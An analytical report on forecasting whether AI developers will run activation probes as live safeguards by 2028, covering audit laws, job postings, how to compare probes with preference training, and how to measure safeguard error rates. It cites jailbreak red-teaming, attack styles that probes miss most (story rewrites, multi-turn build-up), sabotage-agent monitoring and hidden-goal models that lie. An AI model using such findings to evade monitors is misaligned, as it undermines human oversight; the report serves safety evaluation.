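Practice can also change before the law does. Google and OpenAI have put probes into live products, though no known law requires them. Because probes are inexpensive, a rule that safeguards must work could encourage their use without mentioning them.

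A better question would be whether a binding law requires developers to examine activations or weights. Forecasters should also ask whether a named developer does so, because a law could be in force for months before anyone complied, and a developer could use the methods without a law.

### What an Illinois audit would have to report

Illinois' audits are the most promising of the mandated disclosures, because an auditor might inspect systems that outsiders can't see. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, if that is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied and where it deviated. A summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report are public (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of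 AI regulation*, 2026). The report also goes to a state agency and the attorney general.

Legal commentators describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues describe it as a check on compliance, as does Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. The NYU centre adds that the standards are the company's own. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors "examining model risks and mitigations", which could mean that they test whether a safeguard works.

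If the audit only checks compliance, whether a probe appears in the report will depend on what the developer promised. An auditor can confirm that a company kept a promise of "real-time monitoring for biological misuse" without mentioning what the monitor reads. If the company had promised to run an activation probe on all traffic, the auditor would have to look for the probe. Developers have a reason to prefer the vaguer promise, because a specific one is easier to break and the auditor has to report deviations. The audits could therefore make frameworks less informative, although it is too early to know.

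A summary like this invented one would be useless for a question about probes:

> The developer maintained safeguards against catastrophic misuse and substantially complied with its framework.

An auditor could resolve the question with a few more details:

> From 1 July to 31 December 2028, a classifier that reads the model's activations scored every request in the developer's main chat product. When it flagged a request, the system stopped the answer. We confirmed this from the production code and a sample of logs.

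The last sentence matters because an auditor who only interviewed staff would be repeating the developer's account. In a real summary, the auditor should also name the model and state whether the probe was a credited safeguard.

An auditor could also provide good evidence for a NO, which system cards almost never do. If the auditor listed every live safeguard and stated that none read activations, a resolver could rely on that. If the developer had redacted the report's passage on safeguards, the resolver should record "unclear".

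### When the reports are due

| Disclosure | When | Who sees it | Could it confirm a live probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | With each new frontier model | The public, with redactions | Only if the developer names the probe |
| EU Model Report | With each release, then usually every six months for the most capable models | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes for the AI Office; the public summary may be too vague |
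| SB 53 summary of internal-use risks | Every three months by default | California officials | Not for forecasters |
| SB 53 incident report | Yearly from January 2027 | California's governor and legislature | No; it is anonymised and aggregated |
| SB 315 audit | Yearly duty from January 2028 | Illinois officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted copy | Yes, if the auditor describes the safeguard |
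| SB 813 verifier's report | At least 12 months after designation | California's legislature and a state agency | No; it covers the verifier's own methods |
| AB 1405 register | By 1 January 2029 | The public | No; it lists auditors |

The Illinois duty begins a year before the forecast's deadline, but when the first audit must be finished is unconfirmed. Developers have 30 days to publish after receiving the auditor's report. To guarantee publication by 31 December 2028, the auditor would have to deliver the report by 1 December.

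An audit covering all of 2028 can't finish until 2029. If the auditor took three months to write the report, the developer would receive it at the end of March and could wait until 30 April to publish it, missing the 31 March cut-off that works for system cards. A question writer who wants to use these audits should still require the probe to be running on 31 December 2028, but accept evidence until 30 June 2029. The report must also cover 31 December, since an audit from the middle of 2028 can't show that a probe was still running then.

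Reports from verifiers under SB 813 will probably come even later. California has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating verifiers, and a verifier designated that day couldn't report before 1 January 2029.

The Illinois legislature could also delay or repeal its audit requirement before the first report is published. New York removed its audit requirement before the RAISE Act took effect, and an earlier version of AB 1405 would have started California's register in 2027 instead of 2029. The resolution criteria should therefore accept an audit report as one possible source and should not annul the question just because no report appears.

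## Job postings and team structure as early indicators

A job posting can appear a year or more before the new employee finishes the work, while an audit covering the end of 2028 won't be available to forecasters until 2029. A developer that wants to run a probe on every customer request needs engineers who can build it into the software that serves the model, and if it has to hire them, it will probably advertise the jobs first.

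Using a job posting to forecast deployment requires estimating how long each step takes. Suppose a company needs three months to fill a post, the new engineer needs three months to learn the company's systems, and the team needs another six to build and test a probe. The probe would then go live a year after the posting, so one that goes live on 31 December 2028 would follow a posting from the end of 2027, and a posting from late 2028 would be evidence about deployment in 2029.

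By 25 May 2025, Google DeepMind was advertising jobs in a new subteam called Applied Interpretability, whose work would include helping to build probes to detect whether people were using a deployed system for cyberattacks. At least seven months later, in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported that Google had put such probes into Gemini.

This case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google might have deployed the probes at about the same time without hiring anyone. Google DeepMind explained in the advertisement that Arthur Conmy, who would run the subteam, had already helped build internals-based mitigations into production models for less serious safety problems. That project had solved the awkward engineering problem of working with activations inside highly optimised code, and later projects could reuse the solution with much less work. Another team was already working on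 defences against cyber misuse, including probes. The subteam would start with only Conmy and one new hire.

### What the companies are advertising for

A useful posting would both describe work on customers' requests and make clear that the system reads activations. Most current postings do only one.

Research job postings mention model internals but not live traffic. OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026) lists among the duties to "develop and carry out a research plan in mechanistic interpretability". Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (online in April 2026) includes bringing research into "production safety audits". These audits are of frontier models, so "production" here doesn't mean the engineer will monitor customers. One sample project is a system for steering models at scale, but it is meant for safety research.

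Postings for Anthropic's safeguards teams, by contrast, describe production work but don't make clear whether it involves probes. *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards ML Infrastructure* (2026) describes building services that are "critical safety pieces on the token sampling and generation path". That is clearly live work, but the posting never mentions probes. Another job is to deploy "new safety classifiers as they ship from research", and a third is to run "classifiers, detection signals, and enforcement policies" on cloud partners' systems. Anthropic also calls its probes classifiers, so any of these jobs might involve them.

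The infrastructure engineer will also maintain a registry of which safeguards are running in production, on which model, who deployed them, and when. An auditor with access to that registry could answer most of a resolver's questions in an afternoon. The posting is good evidence that Anthropic wants such a registry, but it doesn't show which safeguards it would list.

Two other Anthropic posts come closer to combining work on live systems with work on model internals. *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) lists "Interpretability or probes" as desirable experience, although the duties mention only classifiers and other detection systems. *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* describes a new team that tests prototypes on stored data and "subsets of traffic" before other teams put them into production. Experience with steering vectors would help an applicant, but no duty requires it. The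 companion post, Anthropic's *[Pipeline] Software Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, is for engineers who will turn those prototypes into live services, whatever methods the prototypes use.

OpenAI also advertises monitoring jobs that may not involve activations. The live systems it mentions in the *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* posting are code review and action monitoring. The *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* job is on a team that mostly studies whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour.

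Under one general job title, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists duties that include interpretability research and, separately, putting "adversarially robust AGI control systems" into production. Someone hired through this posting might do either or neither.

There is no confirmed current posting at Goodfire. A hire there would be weak evidence about large developers anyway, because Goodfire sells its tools to other organisations and also works on science. A new interpretability engineer might therefore never work on a chatbot. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire's most significant collaboration was with the Arc Institute, on a model of DNA, and in August 2025 it announced a partnership with a materials science group.

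Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all disclosed activation probes in live use, but no known job posting at any of them lists running such probes on customers' requests as a duty. A forecaster who waited for an explicit posting would have missed all of these deployments.

### When a team changes direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders in 2025, after simple probes had done better in the team's tests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected "many practical ways" to use probes for inexpensive monitoring, and Google later deployed them. An outsider could easily have misread the team's decision as a sign that the company was losing interest in safeguards based on model internals.

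The team didn't abandon sparse autoencoders (SAEs) either. It had written that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs", and Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explained that SAEs weren't useless but didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

Whether the decision was bad news for interpretability as a whole depends on how interpretability is defined. In a discussion with the team, the researcher Sam Marks argued that when ordinary methods beat sparse autoencoders, people should become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He counts a probe as an ordinary method if the developer uses it only as a classifier. Google DeepMind took a broader view in its job advertisement, welcoming anything that uses a model's weights or activations.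 A forecasting question about internals-based methods should use the broader definition.

The later turn to practical problems probably made deployment more likely. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda had lowered his ambitions for the field from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". But practical work doesn't have to use a model's internals. In 2026, Engels and other members of the team published research on filtering fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's August 2026 posting associates interpretability with explaining models' behaviour and studying their awareness of tests. A bigger interpretability team could do much more of this work without putting any new probes into production.

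Lindsey describes Anthropic's move towards work that could affect safety within 6 to 18 months. This is also modest evidence that interpretability will have some practical use by the end of 2028, but that use could be another pre-release audit.

### How far a posting should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a developer will deploy a new internals-based safeguard within a year, then sees a posting for engineers with experience of probes. If such a posting is twice as likely when deployment will follow as when it won't, Bayes' rule gives

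P(deployment | posting) = (2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.4 / 1.2 ≈ 33%

The odds of deployment rise from 1:4 to 2:4, so after the posting, deployment is still only half as likely as no deployment. The factor of two is an assumption, and the right factor varies by posting. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Kind of posting | Chance of seeing it if deployment follows | Chance if it doesn't | 20% becomes, if it appears | 20% becomes, if it doesn't |
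|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| General work on live safeguards | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Experience with probes desirable | 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Running probes on live traffic is a duty | 40% | 8% | 56% | 14% |

Research positions get a factor of one because companies advertise them almost all the time, so a posting doesn't help forecasters distinguish the years before a deployment from other years. Anthropic was already recruiting for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* in 2024, and OpenAI's posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability*, online in June 2025, has the same team description as the 2026 posting.

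The best justification for a factor of two would be a record of past cases. For each developer and year, a forecaster could note whether a relevant job posting appeared and whether a deployment followed. Suppose postings appeared in 6 of 10 cases where a deployment followed and in 3 of 10 where none did. The ratio is two, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.9, so the updated forecast could be anywhere from 15% to 59%. The real record is probably even smaller, because so few developers have disclosed a deployment.

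The true factor is probably now lower than two at the largest developers. They already run probes, so they need engineers to maintain them whether or not they plan to deploy anything new. Google's production code can already read activations, so its next probe may need no new staff. Teams can also automate some of the work, as Kramár and colleagues did when they used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs. A posting that mentions probes would be stronger evidence if it came from a developer that doesn't run any yet.

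### Faults in the data

One job can appear as several postings. Three independent postings that each doubled the odds would raise a 20% forecast to 67%, but three copies of one advertisement should raise it only to 33%. Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) is the April post under a longer title, though a job board dates it 9 July. The same board dates an infrastructure post 10 July, but that post was already online in January as Anthropic's *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards*. Both kept their ID numbers, so a forecaster should count IDs and ignore the boards' dates.

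Companies also rewrite postings without replacing them. The record for Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* gives a first publication date of 9 October 2025 and an update on 21 August 2026. The current text asks for experience with probes, but this may be a much later addition, because in January 2026 the posting under the same ID described the duties quite differently. Dating the current text to October 2025 would imply that Anthropic was looking for experience with probes about two months before it began its shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Safeguards Research*, which was online in October 2025, mentions classifiers and detection models but not probes.

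A posting may lead to no hires or to many. Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) has closed to applications, which could mean that Anthropic filled the job, cancelled it or had enough candidates. The "[Pipeline]" label on the Safeguards Labs post suggests that Anthropic is collecting candidates for several possible vacancies.

Companies can also staff a project by moving people they already employ. Joshua Engels, who co-wrote the Gemini probes paper, now works on post-training science and alignment stress testing, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. A job posting would not have revealed this move. Reorganisations cause the opposite error, because a new team may advertise for work the company already does. OpenAI has advertised, under a different team's name, much the same oversight work as in the Alignment Oversight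 post.

Company growth can inflate a count of job postings, but this is the easiest fault to correct. In July 2026, a job board listed 408 open roles at Anthropic. Suppose 6 of them mentioned probes, compared with 4 of 200 a year earlier. The count would have risen by half, while the share would have fallen from 2% to 1.5%. Even the share could mislead if the company had mainly been hiring salespeople, so a better denominator is the number of postings for technical safety work. That number would also include jobs on competing methods, such as Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, a role developing training methods to make Gemini safer.

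Finally, companies delete old postings. A forecaster who wants to compare shares in 2028 with shares today has to start saving copies now.

### Questions that postings can resolve

Postings can resolve a question about what a company advertises, provided the writer fixes the source, the dates and the wording that counts:

> Will any Google DeepMind job posting saved in 2027 include among its duties building or running a system that reads a model's activations while the model handles customers' requests? Mentioning this work only as desirable experience does not count. The resolver uses copies of every open posting on the company's careers site, saved on the first day of each month. The question resolves NO if no saved posting lists this duty, and the resolver annuls it if more than two months' copies are missing.

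This question uses saved copies of job postings because the resolver can check them, while an unsaved posting that was online for a week in March might leave no trace. For a question about the share of postings, the writer would also need to define technical safety work and count each posting ID once. Neither question would show how many people the company hired, because that would require the company's staff figures.

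A job posting can't show whether a safeguard is in use, because the company may never fill the job, the project may fail, or existing staff may deploy a probe without the company advertising a job. The exception is a posting that describes what the company already does. For example, OpenAI writes in its post on monitoring written reasoning that its systems are "actively used on OpenAI's largest RL training runs". If a developer described a probe on a named product in the same way, a resolver could accept this as a written statement by the developer, as long as it was as specific as a system card would have to be.

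## What "dominant" could mean, and whether the methods compete

If system cards, audits and job postings together revealed every safeguard a developer was running at the end of 2028, a resolver would know whether the developer used activation probes. The resolver still couldn't say whether preference optimisation "dominated" the developer's safety work, because that requires comparing methods. There is a serious objection to making that comparison at all.

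### The complementarity objection

Preference optimisation shapes what a model tends to do on every request. An activation probe detects particular events, such as a request for help with a weapon, without changing those tendencies. According to the objection, the 2028 forecast is ill-formed because the two methods serve different functions and developers need both. Asking which one dominates would be like asking whether brakes or airbags dominate the safety of a car.

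The description of preference optimisation is fair. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini partly because training a model to reject harmful requests isn't yet robust enough on its own. The description of probes is fair too, but the dispute behind the forecast is about internals-based methods in general, and some of those also shape a model's tendencies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring a model and modifying its mechanisms as separate goals of the field. Steering a model, or using a probe's score as a training reward, does much the same job as preference optimisation.

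A method that detects a problem may still be useless for correcting it. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering failed to correct hallucinations in all seven models tested. Even for detection, the model's confidence in its own output worked at least as well as a probe in all but the smallest models.

The best evidence for complementarity concerns probes and external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 jailbreak attempts with a probe and two external classifiers. The two classifiers' rankings of the attempts resembled each other more than the probe's ranking resembled the better classifier's. A weighted average of the probe's and that classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two classifiers, which took more compute. Anthropic summarises the finding as "the probe appears to see things the external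 classifier can't, and vice versa". The team chose the weights using the same attacks it reported results on, which biases the results in the combination's favour, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Kramár and colleagues also found that no method was best on every kind of input. When a model rewrote cyberattack requests as stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them and the probe they selected missed 42%. On requests altered with known jailbreaks, Flash missed 8.7% and the probe missed 2.4%.

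One critique of probes is that they learn only surface patterns, which a count of short word sequences could detect just as well. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a version of this critique on six combinations of safety classifier and dataset. A probe on the classifier's own activations caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. A control that used only surface features of the text caught between 7% and 56%, and was at least 21.6 percentage points worse in every combination. This probe predicted a classifier's mistakes, so the result may not apply to probes that read the activations of the model being guarded.

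In some cases, a model's text doesn't show whether it is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested two models, only one of which had been trained to have a particular hidden goal. When asked, both denied having it. With their written reasoning removed, the denials looked alike, but given one lie and one honest denial, a probe of the models' activations would score the lie higher 99.5% of the time. The team also tried a method that doesn't read activations, which was to ask each model whether it had been truthful and compare the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this did about as well as the probe, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8%.

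Probes and external classifiers catch different things, but both are detection methods, so this difference can't support the objection that methods with different functions are incomparable. If anything, it shows that methods can be compared by counting what each one catches.

There is much less evidence comparing preference training with methods that change a model's internals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers seven conditions that might make a safety technique fail. It compares several techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and representation engineering, which finds directions for concepts in a model's activations and uses them to change the model's behaviour. By its analysis, five of the conditions would undermine learning from human feedback. Only two, both among those five, would undermine representation engineering: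 a model that learns early to fake good behaviour, and one that generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

Taken literally, this implies that the methods compete, since a developer using representation engineering would gain no extra protection against the seven conditions by adding human feedback. But Dung and Mai consider the two largely compatible. They call their analysis highly exploratory and base it more on argument than on experiment.

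The objection's last step is the weakest. An engineer could compare brakes and airbags by estimating how many more people would die without each. The answer would vary with speed and seat belt use, but the comparison makes sense because both devices affect the same outcome. Preference training and probes can be compared in the same way because both affect how many harmful requests succeed. The objection does hold for forecasts that use "dominated" without naming an outcome, as the 2028 forecast does.

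### Where the methods compete

Even complementary methods share a computing budget. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) added a 23.7% overhead to running the model, and Cunningham and colleagues write that this overhead and the system's refusals limited its use in practice. Probes need far less computation, but a developer might want to run hundreds of them without making users wait longer for an answer. *GateWatch* (2026) presents a probe design for this problem and tests it with 1,000 probes running alongside one model.

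A safeguard can also make another one unnecessary. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, a small external classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a classifier three times its size. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute. Anthropic then replaced it with a probe, which used almost no extra compute and passed on about half as many exchanges. The larger classifier remained, so probes and external classifiers were both substitutes and complements in the same system.

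Hollinsworth and colleagues would like more of this replacement. In one set of tests, AI agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. Thresholds were set to raise false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. On one large agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in sabotaged runs than a monitor that read the agent's actions. The monitor couldn't see the agent's written reasoning, and access to it might have narrowed the gap. But a developer that believed the result could reasonably drop the more expensive monitor.

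Interpretability competes with other safety work for researchers, but less than a headcount would suggest. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that too many people choose interpretability over more neglected safety work, partly because they find the puzzles attractive. He also thought people overestimate how easily researchers can move between subfields, and expected to be much less effective in another one himself. Moving ten interpretability researchers to preference training would therefore add less than ten researchers' worth of work there.

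Training can also interfere with probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two small open models, updated the models and ran the old probes again. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in accuracy in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Storing the model's numbers less precisely, a common way to save memory, caused one in only 1% to 3%. A realignment that needed no new labels repaired every case Duan tried it on. Duan's fine-tuning didn't use preference optimisation, but a developer that retrains its model should still check its probes.

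Finally, a developer has to choose which safeguards its case for release will depend on. It can run ten at once, but it can't test them all equally hard before every launch. If the case depends on a probe, the developer's best red-teamers will spend their time trying to defeat that probe.

### Six ways to measure dominance

Engineers sometimes use "dominates" in a strict sense, where one option does at least as well as another on every measure and better on at least one. Kramár and colleagues use it this way when they write that Gemini 2.5 Flash dominates the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage of a cascade, because it makes fewer errors at every level of cost. By this standard, neither preference optimisation nor probes dominates the other, so a forecast that used the strict sense could have been settled on the day it was written.

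The looser sense needs a metric.

| Metric | What a resolver would compare | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing cost | Computation each method uses for safety over a stated period | The developer; published figures are mostly relative |
| Share of traffic covered | Requests each method can affect | The developer, or an auditor with its logs |
| Share of blocking decisions | Stopped requests, divided up by which method stopped them | The developer, if it logs the cause; users see only a refusal |
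| Number of listed safeguards | Safeguards of each type in the system card | Anyone |
| Number of credited safeguards | Safeguards of each type that the risk conclusion depends on | Anyone, though careful readers may disagree |
| Loss of protection on removal | Extra attacks that succeed once the developer switches a method off | The developer, or an evaluator who can test the system without it |

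The number of listed safeguards is the easiest to observe but the least informative for forecasters. Loss of protection is closest to what people mean by "dominated", but outsiders can almost never measure it.

### An invented case

A safeguard's value depends on the other safeguards used with it. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard, if the failures always coincide.

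Most real cases fall in between. Suppose a developer has preference training (T), an external classifier (C) and a probe (P), and tests every combination against the same attacks.

| Safeguards in use | T | C | P | T + C | T + P | C + P | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 70% | 80% | 75% | 94% | 92.5% | 88% | 98% |

The classifier is the best single safeguard, but removing it from the full set lowers performance by only 5.5 percentage points (from 98 to 92.5). Removing the probe lowers it by 4 points, and removing training lowers it by 10. By this measure, training contributes the most, although it is the weakest of the three when used alone.

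This happens because the classifier and the probe tend to miss the same attacks, so each looks dispensable while the other is running. If their misses were independent, 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of attacks would get past both, but 12% do.

To calculate each safeguard's share of the blocking decisions, the developer has to credit each stopped attack to one safeguard. The obvious rule, crediting whichever acts first, makes the shares depend on the order in which the safeguards run.

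| Order of acting | Stopped by T | Stopped by C | Stopped by P |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, C, P | 70 | 24 | 4 |
| T, P, C | 70 | 5.5 | 22.5 |
| C, T, P | 14 | 80 | 4 |
| C, P, T | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| P, T, C | 17.5 | 5.5 | 75 |
| P, C, T | 10 | 13 | 75 |
| **Average** | **31.9** | **34.7** | **31.4** |

The safeguard that acts first gets most of the credit for stopping attacks, so a developer could change which one looks dominant by reordering the checks, without stopping any more attacks.

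The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the gains from cooperation. Interpretability researchers also use them to estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For safeguard i, with v for the percentage of attacks that a set of safeguards stops,

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(i and everything before it) − v(everything before it)]

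The values add up to 98 and don't depend on which check the engineers ran first. The classifier now leads, but by less than 3 points. If the probe alone stopped 82% of attacks instead of 75%, and nothing else changed, the probe would lead by 33.8 to 33.5.

How the resolver groups the methods matters even more. If the classifier and the probe count as a single monitoring system, removing it lowers the score by 28 points (98 − 70), compared with 10 for removing training. Training then ranks last instead of first on the same metric and data, so a forecaster could choose the grouping that suits their view of preference optimisation.

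Sharma and colleagues published a comparison of this kind for a real system, using a sample of prompts from people paid to break it. About 16% of the prompts worked on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. In this order, training seems to contribute 2 percentage points, the input classifier 12 and the output classifier 1.5, but the output classifier may look minor because it was added last.

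The choice of attacks also affects the result. These attackers had faced a system with classifiers, so many had reworded their questions to look harmless, which probably explains why so few worked even on the model without safety training. In a separate automated test with questions about chemical weapons, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against safety training alone and under 5% once improved classifiers were added. Neither test measured how often safety training stops an undisguised request, where it presumably does best. The classifiers in the first test would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a fair comparison would hold the false-alarm rate constant.

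### One stack, six results

A developer could preference-train every model and guard each one with the cascade Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe screens every request and an external classifier helps assess the suspicious ones.

| Metric | Leader on this stack |
|---|---|
| Share of computing cost | The external classifier while the product runs; possibly preference training if its one-off cost counts |
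| Share of traffic covered | A tie between preference training and the probe, at 100% |
| Share of blocking decisions | Unclear, because the probe and classifier decide together |
| Number of listed safeguards | Whichever type the developer divides into the most parts |
| Number of credited safeguards | Depends on the developer's argument for release |
| Loss of protection on removal | Depends on what takes the missing safeguard's place |

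The cost metric favours expensive methods. Nearly all the cascade's running cost comes from the external classifier. If engineers made that classifier ten times cheaper without changing its outputs, its share would fall even though it protected people just as well. Preference training also makes the model helpful and polite, so someone would have to decide how much of its cost to count as safety.

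When two methods both reach every request, coverage can't distinguish between them or reflect later changes in their importance. The sceptic and the optimist could each claim every year that this metric supports their view.

In blocking decisions, Anthropic gives the probe's score slightly more weight than the classifier's, but the weights don't measure each method's share of the decisions. The combined score cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe had escalated. How much the classifier contributed to that depends on how widely each score varied, which the weights don't show. The model's own refusals might not appear in the blocking log at all.

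A count of listed safeguards depends on how the developer writes its list. A resolver could count the six cyber probes on Claude Opus 4.6 as six safeguards or one. It is better to count the safeguards that the developer credits in its argument for release. If the resolver asks only whether that argument would hold without probes, the developer gains nothing by splitting one probe into six. But when a stack includes both a probe and an external classifier, the developer might credit "our classifiers" as a whole, and the resolver couldn't separate the two.

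The effect of removing the probe depends on what the developer does instead. If the developer switches it off and changes nothing else, no exchange reaches the external classifier, so neither provides protection. If the classifier reads every exchange instead, protection may hardly change, but the computation required rises more than tenfold. The developer could also bring back the small external classifier that the probe replaced. Testers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts on the older system with that classifier, and 1 in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the probe about half the time.

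Removing all preference training would be an even stranger test, because the model might then follow instructions too poorly for anyone to release it. A developer could instead keep the training for helpfulness and remove only the part that teaches the model to refuse. Anyone writing a question about removal has to specify which of these they mean, and whether the developer may refit its probes to the changed model.

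### Separate questions, and one for a panel

A question writer should drop "dominant" and ask about the parts of the dispute that evidence can settle:

- What share of requests to the developer's main product can an internals-based method affect?
- Does the developer's argument for releasing its newest model depend on such a method?
- Has the developer or an outside evaluator published what happens to protection without it?

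These questions leave out whether preference optimisation is still in use, since the optimist and the sceptic would probably both expect it to be. They also allow more than one method to succeed. For example, the second question would still resolve YES if a developer credited both its training and its probe.

One reason to also keep a question judged by a panel of experts is that the separate questions might all resolve without settling the argument. Suppose a probe covers all traffic, the developer credits it, and nobody publishes a removal test. An optimist would say that safety now depends heavily on internals-based methods, and a sceptic would answer that the probe stops a few hundred requests a day while training shapes millions of answers. They disagree about importance, and a panel could at least record what informed people think. A panel is also harder to game than a count, because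 a developer probably couldn't fool it by renaming one probe as six.

The writer should make the panel's task as narrow as possible. Each member could answer the same question about a named developer: if its other safeguards stayed in place, would losing its preference training against harmful behaviour cause more serious harm over one year than losing all its internals-based methods? Members should see the answers to the separate questions before voting, and vote without consulting one another.

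The question should resolve to the share of members who choose preference training, not to the majority's choice. If each of nine members independently has a 60% chance of choosing it, a majority will choose it about 73% of the time, so the majority's verdict will look firmer than the members' opinions are. Members should also be free to answer that the two losses can't be compared. The rules should say in advance that the question is annulled if most members give that answer, because they would have accepted the complementarity objection.

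## Asking whether a safeguard works, not only whether it exists

A developer can run a probe on every customer request, let it block answers, and still stop almost no attacks. Kramár and colleagues tested an older design for Gemini that averages a linear probe's scores over the whole prompt. In very long prompts, it missed 99.1% of the cyberattack requests and flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it was less than twice as likely to flag a harmful prompt as a harmless one. If Google had put this probe into a main product, a question about whether Gemini had a live activation probe would have resolved YES.

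A presence question asks whether a safeguard is in use, while an efficacy question asks how well it works. The writer of an efficacy question therefore has to decide how someone will measure the safeguard's performance.

### Error rates

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a safeguard flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses, and the detection rate is the share it catches. Neither error rate means much alone, because a probe can avoid all false positives by flagging nothing, or all false negatives by flagging everything.

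Researchers often summarise a probe with its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that ordinary AUROC does not reliably predict performance at the low false positive rates a product needs. They instead used a version that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lower ones.

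For human attackers, Anthropic uses the vulnerability discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that testers find per thousand attempts. A vulnerability is high-risk if one method of attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Each answer must get at least half the score that a model without safeguards would get on a grading rubric.

### Most flags are wrong

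Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a safeguard detects 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Among 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful. The safeguard flags 95 of them, along with about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its flags are right. In general, if π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate,

share of flags that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

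For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. But if harmful exchanges became a hundred times more common, 66% of the flags would be correct without any change to the safeguard. The share of correct flags depends on how many people are attacking, so it is a poor measure for an efficacy question.

A resolver can use production traffic to put an upper bound on the false positive rate, but can learn almost nothing from it about missed attacks. When Anthropic ran its probe-and-classifier cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of it. Since harmful exchanges are rare, the false positive rate can't have been much higher than that. But a system that flagged a random 0.05% of traffic would produce the same figure and miss 99.95% of attacks. In the example above, someone looking for the 5 missed exchanges would have to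 search nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so the practical way to measure misses is to attack the system on purpose.

### The Gemini probes, by type of input

Kramár and colleagues measured errors separately on nine kinds of input. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same prompts using written instructions.

| Input | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
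|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False positive | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | False positive | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security requests | False positive | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations | False positive | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
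| Attacks altered with known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The team also combines these rates into a single test error, in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe's test error is 2.64%. The weighting makes sense for a product that receives few attacks, but 2.64% doesn't show that the probe misses more than a quarter of one kind of attack and two fifths of another. Even the averaging probe, which missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, has a test error of only 6.2%. The total is also hard to check. Applying the published weights to the nine rates gives about 4.2%, so the team may have weighted some test sets differently. A resolver should use the separate rates.

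Some of those rates come from small samples. Every reported figure for legitimate security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the selected probe probably flagged 7 of 61 conversations. The true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

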